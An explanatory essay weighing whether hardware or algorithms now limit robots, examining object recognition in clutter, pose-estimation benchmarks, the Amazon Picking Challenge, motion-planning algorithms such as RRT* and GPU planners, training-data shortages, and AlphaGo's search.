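# Does hardware now limit robots more than algorithms do? Computer vision, planning and robot bodies since 2010

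## What it means to say that hardware limits robots

A robot is a programmable machine with powered moving parts that does physical work with some autonomy. Most working robots do one kind of job in surroundings that suit them, such as welding car bodies, carrying goods around warehouses or vacuuming floors. Engineers have wanted for decades to build robots that could do many different jobs in places made for people, such as kitchens and hospital wards. These robots are still mostly found in laboratories, trial deployments and demonstration videos.

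Since about 2010, computers have become far better at recognising objects in cluttered scenes and at planning over very large sets of possibilities, both long-standing obstacles for robots. Some people conclude that hardware now limits robots, meaning the computers, sensors, motors, hands and batteries in their bodies. Others reply that the software that controls the body, or the set of recorded examples that software learns from, still falls short. The answer matters to forecasters because, as VerWey (2026) notes in *Physical AI*, a primer for policymakers, batteries, motors and sensors evolve far more slowly than algorithms.

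### How a robot fetches a mug

Suppose someone asks a robot to bring a mug from a crowded shelf. Cameras and depth sensors first measure the scene. Recognition software then works out which part of the image is the mug, where it stands and which way its handle points. Planning software then chooses an order of actions (move the bowl aside, then reach) and a path for the arm that knocks nothing over. The set of all situations a planner may have to consider is called its state space, and it grows quickly. Ten different objects on a shelf with twenty places can be arranged in about 670 billion ways.

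Control software turns the plan into commands to the motors and keeps correcting them as the arm drifts or meets resistance. It also controls how hard the fingers press, which is called force control. Finally, the actuators, usually a motor with gears at each joint, move the arm and close the gripper. The sensors measure the result and the loop begins again. If the latency, the delay between a sensor reading and the movement that responds to it, is too long, the mug slips before the fingers tighten.

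Lifting a mug is an example of manipulation, which means moving or changing objects by contact. Walking or rolling to a shelf is an example of locomotion. Each independent way a joint can move is one degree of freedom, and VerWey counts roughly 20 to 30 in a humanoid robot. VerWey sorts the hardware of any robot into five systems: structure, actuators, power supply, computers and sensors. Algorithms, or software, are the methods a robot uses to perceive, plan, control its motion and learn.

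Many recent robots combine these stages. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a type of neural network that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, takes images and an instruction and outputs movements directly. A policy is the learned rule that turns sensor readings into movements. Engineers train policies either by imitation learning, in which the policy copies recorded demonstrations, or by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to increase a score.

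### The argument in four premises

The case for hardware as the limit can be set out like this:

- **P1.** Recognition no longer limits robots.
- **P2.** Planning no longer limits robots.
- **P3.** Recognition and planning were the algorithmic obstacles that mattered.
- **P4.** Robot hardware falls short of what useful tasks need.
- **Conclusion.** Hardware now limits robots more than algorithms do.

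Tests in which robots must find objects in clutter bear on P1, and the record of planners on problems with huge state spaces bears on P2. Testing P4 requires comparing chips, touch sensors, motors, hands and batteries with what tasks require of them. P3 needs a test that keeps the robot's body the same but changes what controls it. If newer software or a human operator makes the same robot perform much better, then some algorithmic obstacle other than recognition and planning was limiting it.

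The mug example shows that the argument depends heavily on P3, because control is a stage of the loop that neither P1 nor P2 covers. A robot may identify the mug correctly, plan a faultless path to it, and still crush the handle. As it stands, P3 also doesn't account for training data, the recorded examples from which a policy learns. Data is neither hardware nor algorithm, so all four premises could be true even if a shortage of data limited robots more than either did. P4 proves little by itself, since a robot's body and software can both be inadequate.

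### Finding the bottleneck

One factor limits robots more than another if improving it, with all other factors held fixed, would raise their capability more. The bottleneck is the factor with the largest such effect, which economists would call the largest marginal effect.

The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the definition. Each is the chance that the mug-fetching robot succeeds at a stage if the earlier stages succeeded.

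| Stage | Chance of success | Whole task, if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.99 | 76% |
| Planning | 0.98 | 77% |
| Grasp | 0.80 | 94% |
| Transport | 0.97 | 78% |

The chance that the whole task succeeds is the product, 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.97, or about 75%. Perfect recognition would raise this by less than one percentage point, while a perfect grasp would raise it by 19. Most of this difference arises because grasping can improve by 20 points and recognition by only one. The effect of each extra point is similar, adding 0.94 points to the overall success rate for grasping and 0.76 for recognition.

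Real robots can show the same pattern. *TiPToP* (2026) describes a manipulation system with separate modules, which let its developers trace every failure to one of them. The robot failed in 55 of 173 trials of rearranging objects, a success rate of 68%. Grasping caused 31 of the failures, and mistaken estimates of an object's full shape caused 13. Detection errors, in which the system misidentified or badly located an object, caused 6. In the other 5, the planner did not find a workable plan in time. Without the grasping failures, the success rate would have been at most 86%, and without the detection errors, at most 72%.

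A grasp can fail because of hardware or software, so such a count does not show that robot hands are the limit. If a mug slips, a softer fingertip with a slip sensor might have held it, but so might control software that detected the slip through the existing motors and tightened the grip, or a program that chose a better place to take hold. In the *TiPToP* trials, a neural network had rated many of the bad grasps highly. A better network could have avoided some of them, and a gripper that tolerated less accurate grasps could perhaps have rescued some of the same ones. Identifying the weak stage helps an engineer decide where to look, but separating the effects of hardware and software requires changing one factor and leaving the others alone.

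When a policy merges the stages, even the weak stage is hard to find. For *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), experts watched videos of a policy attempting household tasks and sorted its errors into ten categories, including failed grasps, collisions, confused objects and abrupt halts. The sorting was necessary because a success rate reveals very little about why a policy fails. But knowing that a grasp failed still doesn't establish whether the finger, the policy or the training examples were to blame.

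### Three things that "can" may mean

People who disagree about what robots can do often use different standards. Some count a task if a robot has done it once in a demonstration. Others require the robot to do it reliably, or at a price someone will pay.

Demonstrations are the weakest evidence because a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts (Second Thoughts, *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*). A robot that can do a task once may still be far from doing it reliably. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson challenged the field with a list of 15 household tasks, including peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out. Three and a half months later the startup Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), the robot succeeded in only 52% of attempts and took four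 to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

Small error rates also add up over repeated tasks. A robot that puts away each dish with 99% reliability has a 74% chance of putting away thirty dishes without a mistake, and one with 99.9% reliability has a 97% chance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *3 Laws of Robotics* that after a laboratory demonstration, a technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time, and another decade for each further nine, such as 99.99%. This is a rule of thumb based on his long experience, and progress in software may shorten the interval.

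Videos and success rates don't show how much a robot costs to use. Understanding AI reports that a robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the cost of putting it to work. Running the software can be expensive too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026), an analysis of robot benchmarks, reports that the best general-purpose language model on a set of real-robot tests fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in model use.

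The bottleneck can depend on the standard used to judge the robot. A highly sensitive hand might make a robot more reliable but too expensive for any buyer. A cheaper motor won't improve a demonstration, but it may determine whether a warehouse orders a hundred machines.

### Substitutes, complements and data

Hardware and software are hard to separate partly because each can make up for weaknesses in the other. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked whether learning could compensate for cheap, imprecise arms. Their two-armed system, ALOHA, cost less than $20,000 and used off-the-shelf robots with 3D-printed parts. A person guided one pair of arms by hand while a second pair copied the motion, and the researchers used the recordings to train policies for precise tasks that involve a lot of contact. A builder who lacks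 good control software can instead buy better sensors, fit a soft gripper that tolerates errors, or keep the robot in a tidy, fenced-off space.

Hardware and algorithms can also be complements, so that one is of little use without the other. Reinforcement learning existed long before legged robots walked well with it. Sangbae Kim of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) explained in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that robots with conventional motors broke whenever a policy went wrong. His group's springier electric motors survived the mistakes, and the learning method then became useful. The benefit of better algorithms to a walking robot in 2012 would therefore have depended on its motors. A bottleneck always depends on the task and on the present state of everything else.

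Software can replace hardware only up to a point, because its commands act on the world through a body with friction, inertia and springiness. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even the best possible learning algorithm would meet hard limits in current machines.

A shortage of training data also limits robots. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable store of robot movements exists. Much of the data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance in real time. Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, for the sock alone. The roboticist Ken Goldberg told The Robot Report that eight hours of this work yield only eight hours of data, and he puts the target at 100,000 years. A thousand operators working eight hours every day would need about three centuries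 to collect that much.

A better algorithm might need fewer examples, which is one reason to count data as a separate factor. Hardware also affects what data is available. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that videos and human demonstrations lack many of the signals that skilled force control requires. A hand without touch sensors cannot record what a good grip feels like, so a lack of sensors may cause what looks like a data shortage.

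### How the disagreement developed

The argument predates the current wave of humanoid robots. In June 2009 a writer for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with future technologies, visited Willow Garage, a robotics company in Silicon Valley, and asked its researchers how much faster processors would help. Most thought they were not critical. According to the institute's post, *Willow Garage Robotics* (2009), the bottleneck was software: "ideas, algorithms, integration, and experience". The post is unsigned. J. Storrs Hall and Christine Peterson were writing the institute's blog at the time, and Hall is the more likely author because Peterson asked a question about the robot in the comments.

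A follow-up post from the Foresight Institute within the next two weeks complicated this account. One vision program at Willow Garage took 13 seconds per image on a standard processor but handled 60 images a second on a graphics chip, a speed-up of 780 times. The program went from much slower than human vision to somewhat faster, though it recognised nothing new. The writer concluded that in many fields better algorithms had contributed as much as faster processors, and that robotics could draw on both. The writer also thought that mechanical skill was a much older achievement, and that craftsmen in 1900 could have built a steam-powered robot with a human's size and range of motion but lacked the sensing and control for it.

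Seven years later, AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) put more emphasis on hardware. It was the first report of a century-long Stanford study of AI, written by a panel of seventeen experts that included Brooks. The panel expected technical constraints and the high cost of reliable mechanical devices to confine commercial robots to narrow uses, and warned against underestimating how hard it is to build hardware fit for the market. It also complained that few applications were attractive enough for people to buy. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Willow Garage's staff were asking what a research robot could be made to do at all, on a machine that one commenter reckoned cost more than a house, while the AI100 panel was considering commercial products.

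A thread on the forum LessWrong, *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, covers most of the positions that people still hold. The person who started it had long assumed that hardware was the limit, because affordable robots are fragile, slow and rigid. One commenter blamed software, because a robot that can do backflips still can't work out how to rescue someone from a burning building. Another said that hardware and software are not independent. A third blamed return on investment instead, because people are still cheaper than robots for many jobs. When someone objected that this sounded like a hardware limit, the third commenter agreed, but said the problem was cost and flexibility more than raw capability. Another commenter blamed employers for combining a hundred simple tasks into a job such as "janitor", when a fleet of simple machines could divide them up.

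Experts were still divided in 2026. Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that anyone who blames the hardware is "making excuses", while most of the specialists in the same article expected progress to need a combination of hardware and software. That August, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics argued in *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware* that industrial robots already beat people at precise, repeated motions, but people remain much better at assembly and other work that calls for a soft touch. He wrote that software alone will not enable robots to match people at this work.

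Wang Xingxing, chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, had said a year earlier that hardware was generally sufficient and AI far behind, as Xinhua (2025) reported. At first he blamed model design and played down data. Within weeks he was calling both core problems, according to zhangxinyue (2025). By August 2026 he was complaining that robots need retraining for every new task, according to *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from ‘ChatGPT moment’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Both Hurst and Wang sell humanoids, and their opinions suit their businesses. Wang's implies that his machines are ready for better software, and Hurst's that good mechanical design will not become a commodity.

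## Recognising objects in clutter

P1, the premise that recognition no longer limits robots, is hard to test because people use "recognition" for at least three abilities. A robot may need to name an object, such as by identifying part of an image as a mug. It may need to locate the mug to within about a centimetre and tell which way the handle points. It may also need to know the mug's physical state, including how heavy and slippery it is, what it rests on and whether it is full. Naming has improved most since 2010. Some kinds of physical state don't show up in a camera image.

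### Household robots before 2010

In 2007 researchers at Stanford University demonstrated STAIR 1, a robot that fetched a stapler when asked aloud. *STAIR* (Quigley, Berger and Ng, 2007) describes how a motorised camera zoomed in on parts of the scene to find the stapler, since objects are much easier to recognise in sharp close-ups. A fast off-board computer then searched the close-ups using visual features that other researchers had already developed.

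HERB, a "robotic butler" from Intel and Carnegie Mellon University, began with an even narrower method. Its software looked for the ellipses that mug rims make in photographs. This worked only if every mug had a known height and a single colour, and stood upright against a plain background. Srinivasa, Ferguson and colleagues (2009) report in *HERB* that, under those conditions, the robot loaded more than 400 mugs into a dishwasher rack in a day. It failed six times, and each time the mug slipped out of its hand. The team blamed small inaccuracies in the arm's cable-driven joints, which could shift the estimate of a mug's position by 3 cm.

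The team then switched to SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a hand-designed method for describing distinctive spots in an image, such as the corner of a printed letter, so that software can find them again from another distance or angle. The software combined photographs of each object into a 3D model of its spots. It then matched the spots in each new image to the model and calculated where the object had to be for them to line up.

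The researchers tested this on a drink can, a box of rice, a juice bottle and a notebook. The average position error was 0.67 cm, and the robot picked up the object in 91 of 100 attempts, though each object stood alone on a table. Plain objects have few distinctive spots, so the method suited a printed box much better than a white bowl. HERB was already good at planning arm movements through clutter, but it could only reach for objects it recognised.

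### From hand-built features to learned ones

The big change was software that learned its own features. In the yearly contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, programs trained on about 1.2 million examples and then sorted images into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per image. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto missed the right answer on 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

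Their program was a convolutional neural network. It slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds strongly to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Further layers of filters respond to combinations of those patterns, and the last layers turn the result into a score for each category. Training adjusts the numbers in all the filters until the scores match the labels. Engineers no longer had to decide which patterns matter, but they still chose the sliding-filter design. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that this choice contributed a lot to the program's success, so the program didn't learn everything from raw images.

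A single label for a whole photograph is of little use to a robot arm, so researchers soon adapted the networks to detection, which draws a named box around each object, and segmentation, which marks its exact pixels. Segmentation matters in clutter because a gripper has to close on a mug without catching the bowl behind it. At first these networks handled only a fixed list of categories, but newer ones accept written descriptions. Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, outlines every object in an image that matches a short phrase.

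The benchmark *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, November 2026) tested 17 general-purpose vision-language models on photographs of household and industrial objects. Given a description such as "the biggest mug", the models had to draw a box around whatever the description referred to, including any part hidden behind something else. The best, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 72.6%. The score penalises false alarms as well as missed objects and averages over ten standards of how tightly the box must fit, so it is not simply the share of objects found. The strongest models placed most boxes well. Before the benchmark's release, R6D's *11th Workshop on Recovering 6D Object Pose* (2026) listed a best score of 53.7%, so progress has been quick, although the organisers may have changed the test or the list of models in between.

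The models did far worse at drawing three-dimensional boxes on the same photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon was again the best, but it scored only 12.4%, even with looser standards for a good fit. Its boxes usually covered the right object in the image but were at the wrong distance, often by more than the object's size. A robot that relied on such an estimate would miss the object when it tried to grasp it.

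The models' only input was one ordinary photograph, in which a small mug close to the camera can look the same as a large one further away. Most robots have more information than a single photograph provides.

### Measuring distance and orientation

Many robots carry a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. Microsoft's Kinect, a video game accessory that went on sale in 2010, made such cameras cheap. It projected a pattern of infrared dots and calculated distances from how the pattern shifted on the surfaces it hit. Robotics laboratories adopted the Kinect and its competitors within a few years.

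With depth data, software can estimate an object's 6D pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for rotation. Since 2017, researchers have compared their methods on a public benchmark called BOP. Its main score is the percentage of objects whose pose the software gets right, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of "right". According to BOP (2025), the best score for objects that the software had trained on rose from 56.9 to 86.0. The best 2024 score for new objects was 82.5, in a test where the software receives a 3D model of each object and has five minutes to prepare. The seven main BOP datasets contain 132 objects, whereas HERB's builders had used four, all with printed surfaces.

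These scores leave out some of the difficulty. The software is told which objects are in the image, and objects with less than a tenth of their surface in view don't count. The most accurate methods are also slow. Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues (2025), in *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation*, report that the winner took an average of 25 seconds per image. A method that took 0.8 seconds scored 75.9.

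They also found that, for unfamiliar objects, the weakest stage in late 2024 was still finding each object in the flat image, which the software does before estimating the object's pose. The best program at this stage scored 52.0 on objects it had not trained on, against 79.8 for a program that had trained on them.

Factory parts are harder still. In 2025 BOP added three sets of images for bin picking, in which a robot takes parts out of a jumbled container. *IndustryShapes* describes one of them, XYZ-IBD, as cluttered scenes of reflective parts that have little surface texture and partly hide one another. BOP's *Submission* (2025) page for FreeZeV2.2, a method that combines two general-purpose networks without any training on pose data, lists a score of 80% on eight small household objects that block one another from view. BOP reports that the same method scored 64% on XYZ-IBD and 44% on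 IPD, another industrial set. In these tests the software had to identify which objects were present.

Engineers can raise such scores by taking pictures from more than one angle, which clearly beats a single view on industrial parts, according to R6D. They can also give up some generality. Huang (2025), in *Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose*, describes an entry to a bin-picking contest that used a separately trained detection network for each part, to stop the software confusing one part with another. A factory that handles the same few parts all year can do this, but a household robot can't. Methods are still improving. *OV-PEAR* (2026), published in October, beat the strongest earlier method in its comparison by about 13 points on IPD, 7 on XYZ-IBD and 3 on the third set.

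### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Robots in Amazon's picking contest, held yearly from 2015 to 2017, had to find real products and then move them. The contest therefore gives better evidence of how much recognition errors matter to a working robot than image benchmarks, which can't measure this effect.

*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the first contest, held in Seattle. Each robot had 20 minutes to autonomously take twelve target items from the twelve bins of a warehouse shelf and put them in a container. The 26 teams knew all 25 products in advance, and each robot received a file listing what each bin held. A correct pick earned 10 points if the item was alone in its bin, 15 if there was one other item and 20 if there were more, with up to three extra points for awkward products. Robots lost 3 points for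 dropping a target, 5 for damaging an item and 12 for taking the wrong one. The maximum score was 190.

A team from the Technical University of Berlin won with 148 points, making ten correct picks and one wrong one. MIT came second with 88 points and seven picks, and the third-placed team made three picks. About half the teams scored nothing.

Some failures had nothing to do with recognition. One promising robot wound its vacuum hose around its own arm while reaching for a bottle of glue, and some grippers struggled to get past the lip of the shelf. But recognition was also difficult. The rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag, which changed how it looked, and most sensors failed on a pencil cup made of black wire mesh. One team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the overhead lights. In a survey afterwards, the teams rated perception as the hardest part of the task, slightly ahead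 of grasping. The organisers estimated that a person can do a more complex version of the job at about 400 items an hour with very few errors. The best robot managed about 30 an hour and failed 16% of the time.

A year later, identifying known products was close to solved. The 2016 winner, from Delft in the Netherlands, trained a network on about 20,000 product images and then on about 500 labelled photographs of the products in the shelf and container. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2016) reports almost flawless results at 150 milliseconds per image. Locating the products was less reliable. Shiny packaging and poor light inside the bins left the depth camera with few usable points, which disrupted the estimates of the products' position and orientation. The robot had even more trouble finding a collision-free path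 to the target.

In 2017 Amazon made identifying items in its competition hard again by making half the items in each run new and showing them to teams only 45 minutes beforehand. Cartman, a low-cost Australian robot that moves along straight rails, won. As Morrison, Tow and colleagues (2017) explain in *Cartman*, the team photographed each new item in seven positions, which took about seven minutes in all, and spent the remaining time retraining a segmentation network.

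| | Products | Winner's result | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25, all known | 10 of 12 picked | about 30 |
| 2016 | 39, all known | 9 of 12 picked, 11 of 12 stowed | about 100 |
| 2017 | half of them new | 14 of 16 stowed, all 9 available items picked | about 120 |
| A person | | | about 400 |

Morrison and colleagues also ran Cartman for a full day and sorted its failures by cause. The robot succeeded in 622 of 863 picking attempts, or 72%. In 168 of the failures, it never got hold of the item. Errors in finding or identifying the object caused about 46 of these. In about 92 others, the robot had identified the item correctly and could reach it, but the grasp failed. If the 46 had succeeded, the success rate would have been 77%, compared with 83% if the 92 had. This comparison slightly understates the effect of recognition errors, because some of the other 73 failures involved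 items with the wrong weight or the wrong label. One pair of scissors, small and flat, accounted for 40% of the failed grasps.

Companies have since started using picking robots in warehouses. Amazon Robotics reported in 2023 that its Robin arms were separating up to five million packages a day from jumbled piles. In May 2025 Amazon said that a newer robot, Vulcan, which uses touch as well as cameras, could pick and stow about 75% of the types of item in Amazon's warehouses roughly as fast as the company's workers.

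Recognition is also less demanding in warehouses than in homes. Robin only has to find the edges of a package, because the label identifies it. Brooks notes that soft shipping bags and suction grippers have developed together, so that many parcels now suit the machines that lift them.

### Glass, foil, hidden objects and cables

Robots have trouble locating some objects that are easy to recognise. A person or a modern neural network can usually recognise a drinking glass or a foil packet in a photograph. But a depth camera's infrared light passes through the glass and bounces off the foil at an angle, so the distance readings are missing or wrong.

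Cartman's builders used a camera of this type and knew it would fail on some black or reflective products, so they gave the software three ways to choose a grip. Where possible, it analysed the object's surface in detail. If the depth readings were patchy, it aimed for the middle of the points it had. If there were no reliable readings, it estimated the object's position from the colour image and lowered the gripper until the suction sensor or a set of scales under the container registered contact. This allowed the robot to pick up objects that its depth camera could hardly measure, though less precisely.

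Heavy clutter makes objects harder to identify and locate. Cartman's network became less accurate as the number of objects in the scene grew. When the robot had to empty a container, it worked around this by taking the topmost items first. When it had to find a particular item, it took close-ups or moved other items out of the way. The Delft robot moved five items aside during its winning run, and two of those moves let it reach a product it needed. Moving items takes time, but a robot that can do it doesn't need to recognise everything in one look.

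A tangled cable is easy to identify, but six numbers can't describe its pose because it has no fixed shape. The robot needs to know the cable's path and which strand is on top at each crossing. A tangle with ten crossings has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of over and under, and only some of them are knots. A clear photograph is enough for the crossings in plain view, but where several strands lie in a bundle, the robot may have to pull one and watch what moves. Cloth has no fixed shape either. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Benjie Holson points out that a wooden block can rest on one of six sides, while a towel can bunch up in countless ways. The BOP pose scores don't cover cables or cloth, since they measure how well software locates and orients objects of fixed shape.

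Other physical properties are invisible. A sealed carton looks the same full or empty, and a book standing freely on a shelf can look much like one wedged between other books. Correll and colleagues point out that pulling out the wedged book is a different task, because the robot has to work it loose before it can grip it properly.

Naming an object can partly make up for this, because the robot can then look up the product's weight. Cartman also weighed each item after lifting it, and reconsidered what the item was if the weight didn't match. But no catalogue lists whether a mug is wet or how full it is, so the robot has to touch or lift the mug to find out.

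### Blaming the camera or the algorithm

A rough way to tell whether software or hardware is the limit is to ask whether a person could do the job from the same camera data. If so, better software should be able to do it too. Otherwise, the robot needs another sensor, another viewpoint or physical contact.

By this standard, the poor 3D scores on BOP-Refer are mostly an algorithmic failure. People judge distances in photographs fairly well because they know how big mugs and drills usually are, and Hodan and colleagues expect that models could learn to do the same. Engineers don't have to wait for that, because a depth camera or a second view supplies the missing distance. The confusion between similar factory parts is also partly algorithmic, because recent methods do much better on the same images.

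Depth readings are missing on glass and foil because of the camera's limitations, although Cartman shows that software can reduce the effect. Different hardware might reduce it further. The IPD images, for example, include some from cameras that record the polarisation of light, which changes when light reflects off a surface. No improvement in image processing will reveal a hidden object or the contents of a sealed carton, because the information isn't in the image.

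Cameras are hardware, so when a robot drops a foil packet because its depth camera returned no data, the failure counts against P1 but supports the conclusion that hardware limits robots. If the robot fails because a network mistook one bracket for another, that counts against both P1 and the conclusion.

### How far P1 holds

P1 is close to true for naming objects. Naming known products stopped being a serious obstacle around 2016, and models can now find most objects from a verbal description, though they still make too many mistakes for a robot that must be right 99.9% of the time. P1 holds fairly well for locating solid, matt objects in reasonable view of a depth camera, but not yet for cables, cloth or shiny parts in a bin. It fails for much of an object's physical state, which cameras alone can't determine.

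In tests of complete robots, bad grasps caused more failures than recognition errors did, in the *TiPToP* trials as well as in Cartman's full-day test nine years earlier. Both robots had to pick up fairly ordinary objects, however, and a robot sorting glassware or untangling cables would probably fail far more often because of recognition errors.

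## Planning over large state spaces

Once a robot has found the mug, it must plan how to reach it. HERB could already plan arm movements through clutter in 2009, but Srinivasa and colleagues reported that each plan took seconds to compute, on computers that the robot contacted wirelessly. In 2016 the Delft robot that won Amazon's contest still struggled to find collision-free paths. Planners have since become far faster, and programs that plan ahead have beaten the best human Go players. Both developments seem to support P2, the premise that planning no longer limits robots.

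A planner can fail because it has too many possibilities to search, or because its description of the world is wrong or incomplete. In the second case, a faster search doesn't make the plans any better.

### How large the spaces are

A configuration is one complete set of joint positions. If each joint of a seven-joint arm can take 100 positions, the arm has 100⁷, or 10¹⁴, configurations. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need 28 hours to check them all. A body with 30 such joints has 10⁶⁰ configurations, and the same computer would need 10⁵¹ seconds. About 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds have passed since the Big Bang. The board game Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, a number that Tromp and Farnebäck calculated exactly in *Combinatorics of Go* (2016).

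These counts exaggerate the difficulty, because a planner needs only one good route and can ignore almost everything else. An arm with plenty of free space can take nearly any path. But Karaman and Frazzoli (2011) note in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* that even a basic version of motion planning is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Early practical planners, which divided the space into cells or steered the robot with imaginary forces, mostly worked only up to about five dimensions.

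### Random sampling

Later planners avoided mapping the whole space by testing random configurations. One of the most influential methods, the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), works like this:

1. Start a tree at the arm's present configuration.
2. Pick a configuration at random.
3. Find the nearest point on the tree and take a short step from it towards the random configuration.
4. Check the step for collisions. If the arm hits nothing, add the new point to the tree.
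5. Repeat until the tree reaches the goal, then trace the branches back to the start.

Random sampling makes the search tree grow into unexplored regions. If a path exists, the chance of missing it falls towards zero as the number of samples grows. The basic algorithm cannot detect that no path exists, so in that case it keeps searching.

RRT's paths are often roundabout. Karaman and Frazzoli proved that extra computing time doesn't fix this, because the length of the path almost surely settles at a value above the minimum. Their own version, RRT*, looks at all the points on the tree within a certain distance of each new point. This distance is

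r = γ (log n / n)^(1/d)

where n is the number of points so far, d is the number of dimensions and γ is a constant that depends on the free space. RRT* connects the new point to whichever neighbour gives the shortest total route from the start. It then checks whether any neighbours would have a shorter route through the new point, and reconnects those that would. Because r shrinks as the tree fills in, the number of neighbours grows only slowly. The path almost surely converges to the shortest one, and the computation stays within a constant factor of RRT's. But "shortest" here means the shortest path around obstacles whose positions the planner already knows.

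### Trajectory optimisation and parallel planners

Trajectory optimisation starts with a complete but poor motion, such as a straight line through an obstacle, and improves it. The software gives the motion a penalty, which rises if the motion is jerky or long, hits something or overloads a motor. It calculates how a slight shift in each part of the motion would change the penalty, makes the shifts that lower it, and repeats. The results are smooth, but the method can get stuck. If the first guess passes a post on the wrong side, small improvements may never move the arm's path to the other side.

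cuRobo, which Nvidia researchers published in 2023, reduces this problem by improving many rough motions at once on a graphics chip. *VaPr* (2023), a study of how to speed it up further, puts cuRobo at about 100 times the speed of an earlier planner on a desktop graphics card, and 50 times on a small computer made for robots.

Ordinary processors can do even better on simple problems. Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki (2023), in *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning*, used instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once. Planners spend most of their time checking motions for collisions. The new software checks eight configurations spaced along a motion at the same time, and rejects the motion as soon as it finds a collision. For a seven-joint arm, the median planning time was 40 microseconds, compared with 17 to 21 milliseconds for standard software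 on the same processor. Consumer processors had included these instructions for ten years, so the improvement came from better software.

A humanoid carrying a box is harder to plan for, because it must keep its balance, both feet on the floor and both hands on the box. Random configurations almost never meet these conditions, so the planner has to adjust each one until it does. Iyer, Chang and colleagues made these adjustments in parallel in *Vectorizing Projection in Manifold-Constrained Motion Planning for Real-Time Whole-Body Control* (2026). For a 30-joint humanoid moving a box between shelves, their planner took less than 12 milliseconds per plan on average. In October 2026, Oh, An and colleagues reported speeds in *PATACON* up to 11 times those of earlier work on similar two-armed and humanoid problems.

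A robot arm may be unable to follow a collision-free path if the planner ignores the weight of the arm and its load. *cuRoboV2* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) built the motors' torque limits into the optimisation. With a 3 kg load, its planner succeeded on 99.7% of test problems, compared with 72–77% for older methods. Eight months later, the same researchers described a faster version in *cuRoboV2-Fast* (2026).

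| Problem | Earlier planners | Newer planner |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-joint arm | 17–21 ms | 0.04 ms (Thomason and colleagues) |
| Two arms, 14 joints | 360–1,500 ms | 2.3 ms (Thomason and colleagues) |
| 30-joint humanoid carrying a box | up to tens of seconds | under 12 ms (Iyer and colleagues) |
| Seven-joint arm with a 3 kg load | 65 ms | 4.4 ms (Sundaralingam and colleagues) |

The first two rows give medians and the newer planners' times in the last two are means. The times don't include recognising the objects.

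The faster version of cuRoboV2 also ran on a real arm that cleared tables and emptied bins. Picking up and dropping an object took 5.93 seconds on average. Moving the arm took 3.75 seconds of that, working the gripper 1.53 seconds, and planning 0.06 seconds, or 1% of the total. Sundaralingam and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this system has shifted from planning to reliable grasping and other contact with objects.

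Even an instant planner would save this robot only 1% of its time, but better plans were still making it more productive in late 2026. The new planner shortened the average cycle by 35% compared with the version published in March, on the same type of arm, mainly because its motions used more of the motors' available speed.

### What AlphaGo and MuZero achieved

Go offers about 250 legal moves in a typical position and lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, used neural networks to avoid searching nearly all of them. A policy network, trained on 30 million positions from human games, suggested likely moves so that AlphaGo could ignore most of the others. A value network, trained on games the program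 played against itself, estimated who would win from a given position, so AlphaGo could judge the position without examining every way the game might end.

AlphaGo's search builds a tree of possible games, one simulation at a time. In each position, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gave the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. At first the bonus dominates, so the search favors moves to which the network gave high probabilities. As N grows, the bonus shrinks and Q matters more. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo combines the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played from there to the end, then updates Q for every move that led to the position. After the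 simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

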